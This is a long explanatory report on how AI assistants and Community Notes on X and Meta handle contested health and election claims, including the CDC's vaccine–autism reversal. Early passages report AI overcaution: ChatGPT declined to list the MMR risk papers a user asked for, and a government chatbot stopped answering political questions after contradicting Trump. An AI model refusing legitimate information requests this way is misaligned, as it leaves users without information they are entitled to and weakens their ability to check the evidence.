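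The government can also stop the chatbot from answering. Legum found that on the day of the launch, it contradicted Trump about grocery prices in the morning, refused a question about them in the afternoon, and answered such questions again by evening. AFP's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot stopped answering some political questions a day after the launch.

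In an informal University of Pennsylvania test, described in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026), ChatGPT cited the CDC's advice to give two doses of measles vaccine but did not follow the agency's new wording on autism. It answered that the best available evidence showed that the vaccine does not cause autism. It therefore assessed the CDC's claims individually, which makes sense when an institution's work varies in quality.

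ChatGPT was less helpful when the testers asked for important papers on the MMR vaccine's risks. It said it would separate real side effects from findings that later research had contradicted, then listed no papers. When the testers asked how to justify to a doctor a decision to refuse vaccination, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions. ChatGPT can defensibly decline to write talking points, but withholding papers weakens the user's epistemic autonomy because she cannot check the evidence herself.

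Comparisons of assistants offer limited help. In a KFF comparison, one user found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot generally identified false health claims, though they sometimes described the truth as more complicated. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* describes a study in which GPT-4 clearly rejected a link between vaccines and autism, although about 10–15% of the language models' health answers were inaccurate. Both tests predate the CDC's reversal. Timoneda's 2026 test is more relevant, and most systems in it held to the consensus on vaccines. But those systems did not search the web, so they may have been repeating the CDC's earlier position.

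### Why chatbot users believe more myths

In May 2026 KFF surveyed 2,480 US adults. The Sing Tao Daily article *美國KFF民調* (2026, in Chinese) reports that 35% of those who used AI for health information at least weekly thought the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never used it for that purpose. Weekly users were also more likely to believe that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles (22% vs. 15%).

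The gap remained after KFF accounted for differences in age, education and political party, but it does not show that chatbots cause these beliefs. People who distrust doctors may be more likely to ask a chatbot. Suppose 230 out of 1,000 adults believe the myth, and 70 of those believers and 130 of the other 770 adults use chatbots weekly. Then 35% of users and 20% of non-users believe it, even though no chatbot has changed anyone's mind.

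Social media could also explain part of the gap, since 37% of people who used it weekly for health information believed the autism myth, compared with 16% of those who never did. KFF did not ask which AI models people used. Researchers could test whether a particular assistant affects beliefs by randomly assigning people to use it and measuring their beliefs before and after.

### Four policies for the same question

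Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism. The table compares four policies for handling sources, including how each would perform if the CDC turned out to be right and the medical profession wrong.

| Policy | Likely answer | What it gets right | If the CDC were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the named agency | Studies have not ruled out a link | It is simple, and outsiders can check that the assistant follows it | The assistant gives the right answer first, but only because it copies every reversal |
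| Follow most professional bodies | Vaccines do not cause autism | One official cannot change the answer | The assistant repeats the error until the profession changes its mind |
| Follow the underlying studies | Strong evidence against a link for MMR, less direct evidence for some other vaccines | It shows where the evidence is strong or weak | The assistant notices only if published studies reveal the link |
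| Report the split | The CDC and medical bodies disagree | The parent learns about the disagreement | The parent hears the correct view, but may dismiss it as the weaker side |

Assistants that followed the agency gave good answers on autism for years, but relying on it also lets one political appointee change an assistant's answer for everyone. Following professional bodies protects against this, although they make mistakes too, as the Academy's old peanut advice shows. If vaccine makers fund the Academy, as the department alleges, an assistant should take that into account, but the funding would not explain why researchers in Denmark found no link between vaccines and autism.

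An assistant gives users the most information by following the studies, if it can judge them. Tayebi Arasteh's test of open models showed that many assistants can't. The CDC's new page also cites reviews and gives precise figures, so a weak model could easily mistake it for a careful reading of the research.

When an agency's reversal puts it at odds with other authorities, the assistant should report the disagreement and say which side has better support. Reporting only the disagreement can produce false balance, because anyone who gains control of one respected agency can create a split without producing any evidence.

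A good answer would combine the studies, the professional bodies and the split:

> No, the best evidence shows that vaccines do not cause autism. Large studies in several countries found that children who get the MMR vaccine are no more likely to develop autism than other children. Researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less directly, but have found no good evidence that they cause autism. The CDC changed its website in November 2025 to say that a link has not been ruled out. The health secretary ordered the change, and the CDC offered no strong new evidence for it. The American Academy of Pediatrics still says there is no link.

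If the CDC turned out to be right, this answer would be wrong, but the parent would at least know the agency's position and where the evidence is thinner.

### Signs of a genuine correction

An assistant that ignored every official reversal would miss the good ones, such as the 2017 reversal of the advice on feeding peanuts to infants, which followed a randomised trial. A developer can look for signs that evidence caused the change.

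| Sign of a correction | The CDC's change in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| New evidence supports it | The CDC relied mainly on reviews from 1991 to 2021, and the large Danish study found no increased risk |
| Staff scientists took part | Political appointees bypassed them |
| Foreign counterparts agree | A WHO expert committee reaffirmed in December 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism |
| The agency judges all studies by the same standard | The CDC criticised MMR studies for being observational, but used weaker observational studies to suggest risks |
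| The person who ordered it had not already taken a side | Kennedy had promoted a link for years |

These signs affect how much a reversal should change an assistant's beliefs. Suppose an assistant starts with a 1% probability that vaccines sometimes cause autism. If staff scientists would be 20 times as likely to reverse the agency's position when a link exists as when it does not, their reversal should raise that probability to about 17%. A long-standing critic of vaccines might order the same change whether or not a link exists. If he is only 1.2 times as likely to do so when one exists, the probability should rise to about 1.2%.

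None of the signs is decisive. The aerosol scientists who challenged the WHO were outsiders, and foreign agencies may agree only because they rely on the same studies. A political change can also restore an accurate statement. If a future health secretary brought back the CDC's old wording overnight without consulting its scientists, the change would add little evidence about vaccines, even though the wording would be more accurate.

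A developer could save dated copies of important official pages and have software flag any change in their conclusions. A reviewer with relevant training could then examine the change while the assistant tells users that the advice has changed and explains what the evidence supports. Urgent warnings, such as a recall of a contaminated medicine, should reach users immediately, because a delay could injure people and a false alarm usually does less harm.

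## How Community Notes selects a note

Kennedy could have the CDC's autism page rewritten because the agency is part of his department, but no official has that power over Community Notes. Users of X write the corrections, other users rate them, and a published formula determines which ones everyone sees. The formula is a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours content rated well by people who usually disagree with each other.

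### From a post to a displayed note

If someone on X posts that this year's flu vaccine gives children the flu, a reader who doubts it can request a note. Under the pilot rules in X's *Request a Note*, she needed a verified phone number and could make five requests a day. X alerted its top writers once a post had five requests or one for every 25,000 views, whichever was more, so a post with a million views needed 40. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, counted 5.9 million requests in the first ten months. Only 6.3% of the requested posts reached five requests, but those posts attracted more than half of all requests. Requests also led top writers to add notes sooner, according to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026).

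Contributors can write notes with or without a request, but they must first earn the right. Twitter said in 2022 that new contributors needed six months on the platform, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. They started with a "Rating Impact" score of zero and could write notes once it reached five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual verdict and falls when it doesn't. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers lose the right if at least three of their last five notes end up "Not Helpful". *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that top writers need a separate "Writing Impact" score of at least 10.

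A contributor now writes a note saying that flu vaccines contain inactivated or weakened virus that cannot cause flu, and links to a source. At first, only other contributors can see the note. X tries to show proposed notes to raters with different points of view, and gives priority to notes on recent posts that it expects to spread widely. Raters choose "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

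The algorithm then marks the note as Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings, and X displays only the Helpful ones to everyone. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs at least five ratings to get a score, but in practice about ten to be displayed. AI programs can also propose notes, but human ratings determine which ones appear. X says its staff cannot edit notes, and the post's author can ask for additional review.

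### The formula

Community Notes, which Twitter called Birdwatch during its pilot, first selected notes by a simple vote count that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A group with enough raters could meet that requirement without persuading anyone else.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

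predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- **μ**, the overall mean, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- **i_u**, the rater intercept, is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- **i_n**, the note intercept, is how helpful raters find this note after the other terms have explained what they can.
- **f_u** and **f_n**, the rater and note factors, place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers the rating.

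The algorithm starts with guesses for all of these numbers and adjusts them until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. Raters who like the same notes end up with similar factors, although nobody labels them as conservative or liberal.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.4, all rater intercepts are zero, and raters form two camps with factors of +1 and −1. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the model must satisfy two equations:

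1 = 0.4 + i_n + f_n
0 = 0.4 + i_n − f_n

Adding them gives an intercept of 0.1, and subtracting them gives a factor of 0.5. In this example, the intercept is always the average of the two camps' ratings minus 0.4, and the factor is half the difference between them. X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40.

| First camp's rating | Second camp's rating | Note intercept | Note factor | Displayed? |
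|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Just |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Yes |

The size of each camp does not affect the intercept in this example. If 90 of the first note's 100 raters belong to the first camp, the note has 90% approval and would have passed the old 84% rule. But its intercept is still 0.1, because the same two values predict every rating exactly. The intercept therefore measures approval that a shared viewpoint does not explain.

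The real algorithm also penalises large estimates, because most raters have rated only a tiny fraction of notes and a few odd ratings could otherwise produce extreme scores. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus

0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on factors, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can. If only the first camp has rated a note, and everyone gave it a 1, the intercept and the factor must add up to 0.6, but the ratings alone don't determine how to divide it. Putting all of it in the intercept gives a total penalty of 0.054, while an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5 give 0.009, the lowest possible total. The algorithm therefore attributes one camp's approval mostly to viewpoint until the other camp has rated the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because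 they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one.

### Thresholds and added rules

In 2022 the algorithm labelled a note Helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or below. It scored every note twice. After the first round it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains that only ratings made in a note's first 48 hours, before it has a verdict, count towards a rater's record, so raters can't improve their records by copying known results.

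The 0.40 threshold was still in the code in June 2025, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. A note's factor also had to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean heavily towards one camp. X's ranking guide had added other rules by March 2025:

- Every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes before it appears. X extends the wait to as much as three hours if a second model predicts that the note will lose its Helpful status. That model considers, among other things, whether ratings arrived in bursts.
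- Raters can tag a note "Incorrect". If the tag is surprisingly common among raters whom the algorithm did not expect to use it, X raises the threshold or blocks the note.
- A note can be marked Not Helpful if a substantial share of raters on both sides of the scale reject it.

### Agreement without a test of truth

The formula does not compare a note with the facts. Contributors must cite a source, but the formula scores their ratings, not the source's content. The rule about "Incorrect" tags comes closest to a test of accuracy, but it also depends on raters' opinions.

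X can therefore fail to display an accurate note. Suppose a note correctly says that large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. One camp rates it 1, but the other distrusts the studies and rates it 0.4 on average. Its intercept is 0.3, so X does not display it. The low intercept does not mean the note is false. An assistant that checks posts against Community Notes should draw no conclusion about a post's accuracy from the absence of a note.

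A mistaken note can appear if both camps share the mistake. If Community Notes had existed in 2001, a contributor might have linked to the American Academy of Pediatrics to correct a post that recommended peanuts for infants. Avoiding peanuts was not a partisan issue, so both camps might have rated the note 0.9. The note would then have appeared with an intercept of 0.5, and the crowd would have repeated the Academy's error.

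Another limit is that the algorithm can discount only disagreement along its single scale of viewpoints, so it counts any bias that both camps share as helpfulness. For example, American conservatives and liberals might both approve of a note that favours their country in a trade dispute. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073.

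Agreement between opposing sides is still better evidence than a simple majority. By Goldman's reasoning, a second opinion adds information only if the person giving it would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A partisan's approval therefore adds almost nothing if he approves every note from his own side, but it adds more when he accepts a note from the other side, whose notes he usually rejects.

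The method also does much of what its designers intended. In their survey of Twitter users, Republicans found the notes it selected about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points more. But a partisan divide remained in a later survey, in which nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

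### Pressure to agree with the outcome

Contributors earn the right to write notes by gaining Rating Impact, which they get when their ratings match the final verdict on a note. A contributor who expects to be in the minority therefore has a reason to rate with the majority or not rate at all. This could make ratings less independent, and agreement between contributors less informative.

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for this effect in data from around October 2022, just after Twitter introduced the score. The share of raters on the minority side of the scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between how they rated a note and how closely its viewpoint matched theirs fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects also attracted fewer notes than other subjects.

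The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, but the numbers would look the same if raters had become less partisan, which is what the designers wanted. Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, which could have changed who took part and how they rated. Long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits the researchers' explanation but does not rule out the others. Researchers could test this more clearly by giving the score to a random half of new contributors and comparing their ratings with the other half's.

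### Coordinated raters

A bridging algorithm makes it hard for one group to get its own notes displayed, because the group also needs support from people who usually disagree with it. Blocking a note is easier, since the group only has to lower a score that may be just above the 0.40 threshold.

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a note correcting an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy gained Helpful status about three hours after the post. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The appeal probably contributed to the change, though other raters may have too. Researchers found at least 20 more such appeals by this channel and one other.

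Truong and colleagues measured the weakness by running X's code on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes deserved to appear. In the simulations, coordinated raters marked down good notes from one side. When these raters made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every good note from that side and had almost no effect on the other side's notes. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated one side's notes, coordinated raters could block 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of all raters.

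The filter on raters compares their ratings with the crowd's verdict, so it removes saboteurs when there are only a few. It fails once there are enough of them to change the verdict, because their ratings then match it.

These percentages are hard to apply directly to X. X's data from June 2025 included 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. But the simulated saboteurs attacked every good note on one side, and a group that targets a single note with 30 ratings needs far fewer people. The simulation also has high error rates without sabotage, and fails to display around 40% of good notes. When every simulated rater rated every note, that figure was 1.3%, so most of these failures come from having too few ratings.

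One repair is to give better raters more influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, multiply the note intercept by a number ρ for each rater. A rater has a high ρ if her ratings, after the algorithm removes her generosity and viewpoint, tend to follow the estimated quality of the notes. If d is what remains of each rating after that removal, the note's score without penalties becomes

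i_n = Σ(ρ × d) / Σρ²

Suppose eight honest raters give a note 0.9 and four saboteurs give it 0. If the overall mean is 0.4 and there is no adjustment for generosity or viewpoint, d is 0.5 for the honest raters and −0.4 for the saboteurs. If everyone has equal influence, the note's intercept is 0.2 and the note stays hidden. If the honest raters have a ρ of 1 and the saboteurs 0.1, the intercept is about 0.48 and the note appears.

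The method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current algorithm's accuracy when tested on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note gets once many ratings are in, not whether the note is true. In simulated attacks added to the real data, the targeted notes' scores also moved substantially less. An attacker could still build up a high ρ by rating honestly for months and then attack only the notes he cares about.

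Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and generosity. This protects people who consistently disagree with the majority, and it improved predictions of new ratings. But Goyal and colleagues warn that a partisan who always votes with his camp can be perfectly predictable while ignoring a note's quality. He could gain influence under Alimohammadi and colleagues' method, but he would have little under ρ.

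Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging raters to judge notes from both sides and watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes displayed from one side. In their simulation, a successful attack cut that share from about 20% to 1%. X could combine this check with either weighting method. Because X publishes its code and ratings, outsiders could run the check too, but attackers can study the same material.

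### How Meta's version differs

Meta built the first version of its Community Notes on X's code. Meta (2025) told its Oversight Board that the system combines the number of "helpful" ratings with a measure of whether they come from people who have disagreed before. A note appears if this "Helpful Consensus" score passes a threshold, which Meta did not disclose.

| | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Right to write | Earned by rating notes first | Immediate once Meta admits a contributor from its waiting list |
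| Rating choices | Helpful, Somewhat Helpful, Not Helpful | Helpful, Not Helpful |
| Display threshold | Published | Not published |
| Ratings data | Anyone can download it | Not available to outside researchers |
| If the post's author objects | Can request additional review | No appeal as of November 2025 |

Meta admits contributors gradually and at random, partly to make it harder for an organised group to join. They must be over 18, with an account at least six months old and in good standing. They can write notes immediately, which avoids the pressure to match the majority that Rating Impact may create on X, but Meta learns less about them before they start. As on X, a note does not reduce a post's reach, unlike the fact-checkers' "False" label that notes replaced in the United States.

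Outsiders can check very little of this. Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* lists around 50 notes from the past 24 hours, and readers must log in to see the rest. Truong and colleagues used X's code for their simulation because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. So nobody outside Meta can tell how far its formula has moved from X's or whether coordinated raters have blocked notes there.

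This matters more as Meta tests the system in Latin America. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people there can sign up as contributors, but Meta has not yet begun publishing notes. Meta has acknowledged that some countries may have too little of the disagreement the system relies on, or may divide along ethnic rather than political lines. If Meta's algorithm uses a single scale of viewpoints, as X's does, that scale will probably follow the largest division among raters. A note that supporters of both main parties like could then appear even if most members of a small ethnic minority consider it false.

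## Judging the crowd: accuracy, coverage, speed and effect

X's formula doesn't check notes against the facts, so researchers have done so. They have also measured how many false posts get a note, how long notes take to appear, and how notes affect sharing. The notes that X displays are usually accurate, but most false posts never get one, and many notes appear too late to have much effect.

### How accurate the notes are

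The most direct audit covers notes about Covid-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), writing in the medical journal JAMA, sampled 205 of the 657 such notes that X displayed in the year from December 2022. They rated 97% of the sample entirely accurate and less than 1% wrong. About half the sampled notes cited highly credible sources, such as journal articles, and 7% cited weak ones, such as blogs.

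The reviewers judged the notes by what medical experts believed at the time, so they would have accepted a note that repeated an error shared by the whole profession. Vaccine safety is also unusually well documented. People writing notes about an event from an hour ago have far fewer sources.

Other researchers have tested ordinary people's ratings without the notes. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) report in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that in several laboratory experiments, groups as small as 15 people identified misinformation as accurately as professional fact-checkers. Matching the professionals is easier than it sounds, because they often disagree with each other.

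Crowds did worse on fresh news. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had ordinary Americans and professionals judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting nor machine learning applied to the crowd's answers matched the professionals. Both methods worked best when the crowd included only people who knew a lot about politics, which suggests that a crowd's accuracy depends on who is in it.

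Even a note that X never approves can mislead people. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was recent, and the note never got past the draft stage, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. X's public data includes drafts like this one, so a developer who gives that data to an assistant should first remove every note without Helpful status.

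### How many notes ever appear

Most notes stay hidden. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so only 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed up.

Raters seldom reject a note outright. *Better with Experience* (2026) examined 48,295 notes about health and found that only 13% reached a verdict, and that 77% of those were rated Helpful. Notes therefore usually fail because too few people rate them or because the two camps never agree. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) points to raters' aversion to effort, which would most hurt notes with long or technical sources.

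More ratings do not always help. In June 2026 a false rumour spread on X about the vote count for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Users proposed about fifty notes, but raters did not reach a consensus and X displayed none of them. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, points out that the evidence was unambiguous. County records and the Associated Press's explanation of its own data feed contradicted the rumour, and a federal prosecutor who looked into it found nothing.

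But the 10% figure makes the system look worse than it is, because several people may write notes on the same post and many notes are not corrections. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, collected about a million English notes and discarded 268,000 because contributors had classified the posts as not misleading.

### How many false posts get a note

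A better measure starts with posts already identified as false. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* took this approach for the 2024 European Parliament elections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Elon Musk had sued, made a similar count for that year's US election (RNZ, 2024). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025 for an analysis in the publication Indicator. The most recent count comes from NewsGuard.

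| False or misleading posts | Who identified them | Share with a note |
|---|---|---|
| 894 posts on X, 2024 European elections | Fact-checkers in 22 countries | 11.7%, including other warning labels |
| 283 posts on X, 2024 US election | Center for Countering Digital Hate | 26%, counting only accurate notes |
| Posts on X since April 2025 | AFP's US bureau | 20.5% |
| Posts on Instagram since April 2025 | AFP's US bureau | 3.0% |
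| About 188 posts on X, 2026 US midterms | NewsGuard | 6.9% |

Press reports disagree about what NewsGuard counted. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) quotes NewsGuard as saying that X failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterms. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear that the figure refers to posts. Thirteen posts had notes, and these were the remaining 6.9%, so the sample must have contained 188 or 189 posts.

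NewsGuard was tracking 27 false claims. For 23 of them (85%), none of the sampled posts spreading the claim had a note. Separately, NewsGuard's *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* counted 382 appearances of the claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026).

NewsGuard has an interest in the result because it sells ratings and lists of false claims that compete with crowd-based checks. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said before the 2024 election that crowdsourcing was unlikely to work on "the increasingly tribal interpretation of news", according to a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. NewsGuard also chose the claims and the posts, and some posts may have received notes later. But its result is not far below those of the other groups, and anyone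 can check its most striking finding, that four false claims by Musk had no notes.

The table is unfair to the crowd when a sample consists of posts that fact-checkers debunked, because the fact-checkers then score 100% by definition and users' notes on other false posts are not counted. Meta replied to Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did under the old programme.

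Professional fact-checkers also miss many claims when their coverage is measured against a list someone else compiled. During the 2022 US midterms, they checked fewer than half of the prominent false or misleading stories about the election. A fair comparison would take a random sample of widely seen posts, have independent reviewers identify the false ones, and count how many had a note and how many had a fact-check.

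Chuai and colleagues studied 98,685 English posts on which at least five users had requested a note. Somebody proposed a note on 53.6% of them, but political posts were less likely to get one than other posts. Posts by Republicans were more likely to get one than posts by Democrats, but the count alone doesn't show whether that reflects bias among the note writers or a difference in how often the two groups post misleading claims.

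### How long a note takes

A note is delayed first until somebody writes it and then until enough raters agree. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a median first delay of 9.7 hours across 1,841 misleading posts. Estimates of the total delay vary with the sample. ProPublica found a median of just over five hours for posts about the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, while Slaughter and colleagues found a median of about 23 hours for the notes they studied. The Columbia Journalism Review found a note on a vaccine post that took twelve days to appear.

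Ordinary replies are much faster. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to recognise comments that challenged a post with reasons or evidence, and the first comment it flagged appeared after a median of six minutes. The true median is probably longer, because the model misclassified about 9% of comments and, with over a thousand comments per post, a wrongly flagged one could easily come before the first real correction. The model also flagged attempts at correction whether or not they were accurate.

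Professional fact-checkers are usually slower still. In the 2022 midterms, the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared. Once a fact-check exists, though, Meta's software can immediately label copies of the post. X has since begun showing notes on other posts that contain the same image or link.

### Why a large effect can be small overall

To measure how a note affects a post, Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023. Notes eventually appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they built a comparison from posts whose notes stayed hidden, weighted so that their combined views, likes, replies and reposts matched the noted post's history until its note appeared. They took any later gap between the post and its comparison as the note's estimated effect. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared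 an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than it would have without one. But over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. The average post would have received 2,234 reposts without a note, and about three-quarters of those came before the note appeared.

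The difference grows with the delay. The second column below follows from the other two.

| Time until the note appeared | Reposts still to come | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes added later in the first two days work nearly as well as earlier ones, but there is less spread left to prevent. Very late notes may even draw attention to a forgotten post, since views after the note were 13.6% higher than expected in the slowest group.

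Posts that never get a note shrink the effect again. Across all misleading posts, the reduction in reposts is

share of reposts on posts that get a note × share still to come × cut after the note

Suppose posts that eventually get a note account for a fifth of all misleading reposts. With a quarter of those reposts coming after the note, and the note reducing them by 46%, the overall reduction is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.46, or about 2.3%. Doubling the coverage would raise it to 4.6%. If notes appeared early enough to precede three-quarters of the reposts, it would rise to 6.9% with no change in coverage. X would gain more from faster notes than from more persuasive ones, because at the current speed even notes that stopped every later repost would reduce misleading reposts by only 5%.

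This helps to explain why studies of the same system seem to conflict. EconoTimes describes a larger study in Nature Communications, covering 237,180 posts and their reposts up to June 2024. It found that notes reduced the later spread of posts by 61.2% but total engagement by only 14.9%, with a weaker effect on political posts and prominent accounts. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement before and after X expanded the system and found no reduction attributable to the notes, which it explained by the delay. An overall effect of a few per cent would also be hard to detect in such a comparison.

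A note may reduce reposts without reducing belief in the post, since some people may still agree with it but not want to share it publicly with a correction attached. The note may not change what the post's author writes later, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 posts with displayed notes to 28,886 similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and found no detectable difference in how often the users who wrote them later posted misleading material.

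Professional labels have a similar effect on the people who see them. Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans and found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. In X's own randomised test, notes reduced likes and reposts by 25% to 34%. The methods differ too much to show which works better, because the experiments mostly asked people what they would share, while X recorded what they did. Unlike notes, Meta's old "False" labels also reduced a post's reach.

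### Whether people trust notes more than experts

Distrust of fact-checkers is a large part of the case for notes. In 2019 Pew Research Center found that 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats.

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some with a community note and others with only a short flag saying that fact-checkers or other users had checked the post. People on both the left and the right trusted the notes more. The researchers concluded that most of the extra trust came from the notes' explanations of what was wrong with the post, which the flags lacked. A fact-checker who put two clear sentences and a link under a post might earn much of the same trust.

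Distrust of fact-checkers also affects behaviour less than surveys suggest. In Martel and Rand's experiments, warnings reduced belief in false posts by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. Notes also seem to work with conservative audiences. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut later reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and 41.8% on left-leaning ones, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

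### How far the crowd relies on institutions

Writers of notes must cite a source, and they often choose an institution. Borenstein and colleagues classified the links in 664,000 English notes written up to January 2025 and found that at least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated Helpful and 1% among those rated Not Helpful. An earlier study found that only 1.2% of links went to fact-checkers, while 55% went to news sites, 18% to research and 9% to reference works such as encyclopaedias. Borenstein and colleagues used a longer list of fact-checkers and also counted the fact-checking pages of ordinary newspapers.

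They conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. The numbers support a weaker claim, because 93% of Helpful notes cite no fact-checker and some writers who cited one could have found another source. Notes depend most on fact-checkers when claims are hardest to check. In a balanced sample of 8,000 notes, 44% of those that cited a fact-checker dealt with a conspiracy theory or a broader false story, compared with 22% of the others. A user can refute an old photograph by linking to the original, but refuting a theory about vaccines and world government takes days of research that few volunteers will do.

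News outlets and official bodies matter more than fact-checkers as sources for notes. The 100 websites that notes cite most include Reuters, the Associated Press, the BBC, the CDC, the FDA and the World Health Organization. Raters therefore often add a second layer of deference by approving a note partly because they recognise its source.

When a CDC page and a community note agree, an assistant should check whether the note cites the CDC before treating it as a second opinion. A note can also become misleading when the page it cites changes. A note that once corrected a false claim about autism by linking to the CDC's page now sends readers to a page that says the opposite.

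### Meta's results so far

Meta reports that its American programme has 1.4 million contributors and has published more than 50,000 notes in about a year and a half. It also says that more than 200 million people in the country saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is one published note for every 28 contributors. He compares this output with the 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union that Meta labelled in 2025 because of fact-checks.

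Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, is comparing labels that software can apply automatically with notes that users must write and rate separately for each post. Most of the 49.3 million labels probably went to copies that Meta's software matched to an existing fact-check. But copies are a large part of what people see. Meta's statement that notes have doubled the daily volume of fact-checks is plausible only if Meta left the copies out.

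The 2026 midterms were the first US national election since the change. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) used a data feed behind Meta's public page to collect 6,519 notes published in the month before the vote. That is about 210 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. An AI model classified 1,669 of them as about US politics, and he agreed with 90% of the classifications he checked by hand. Some notes corrected politicians, whom Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to check. Many others added opinions or unnecessary context rather than checking facts.

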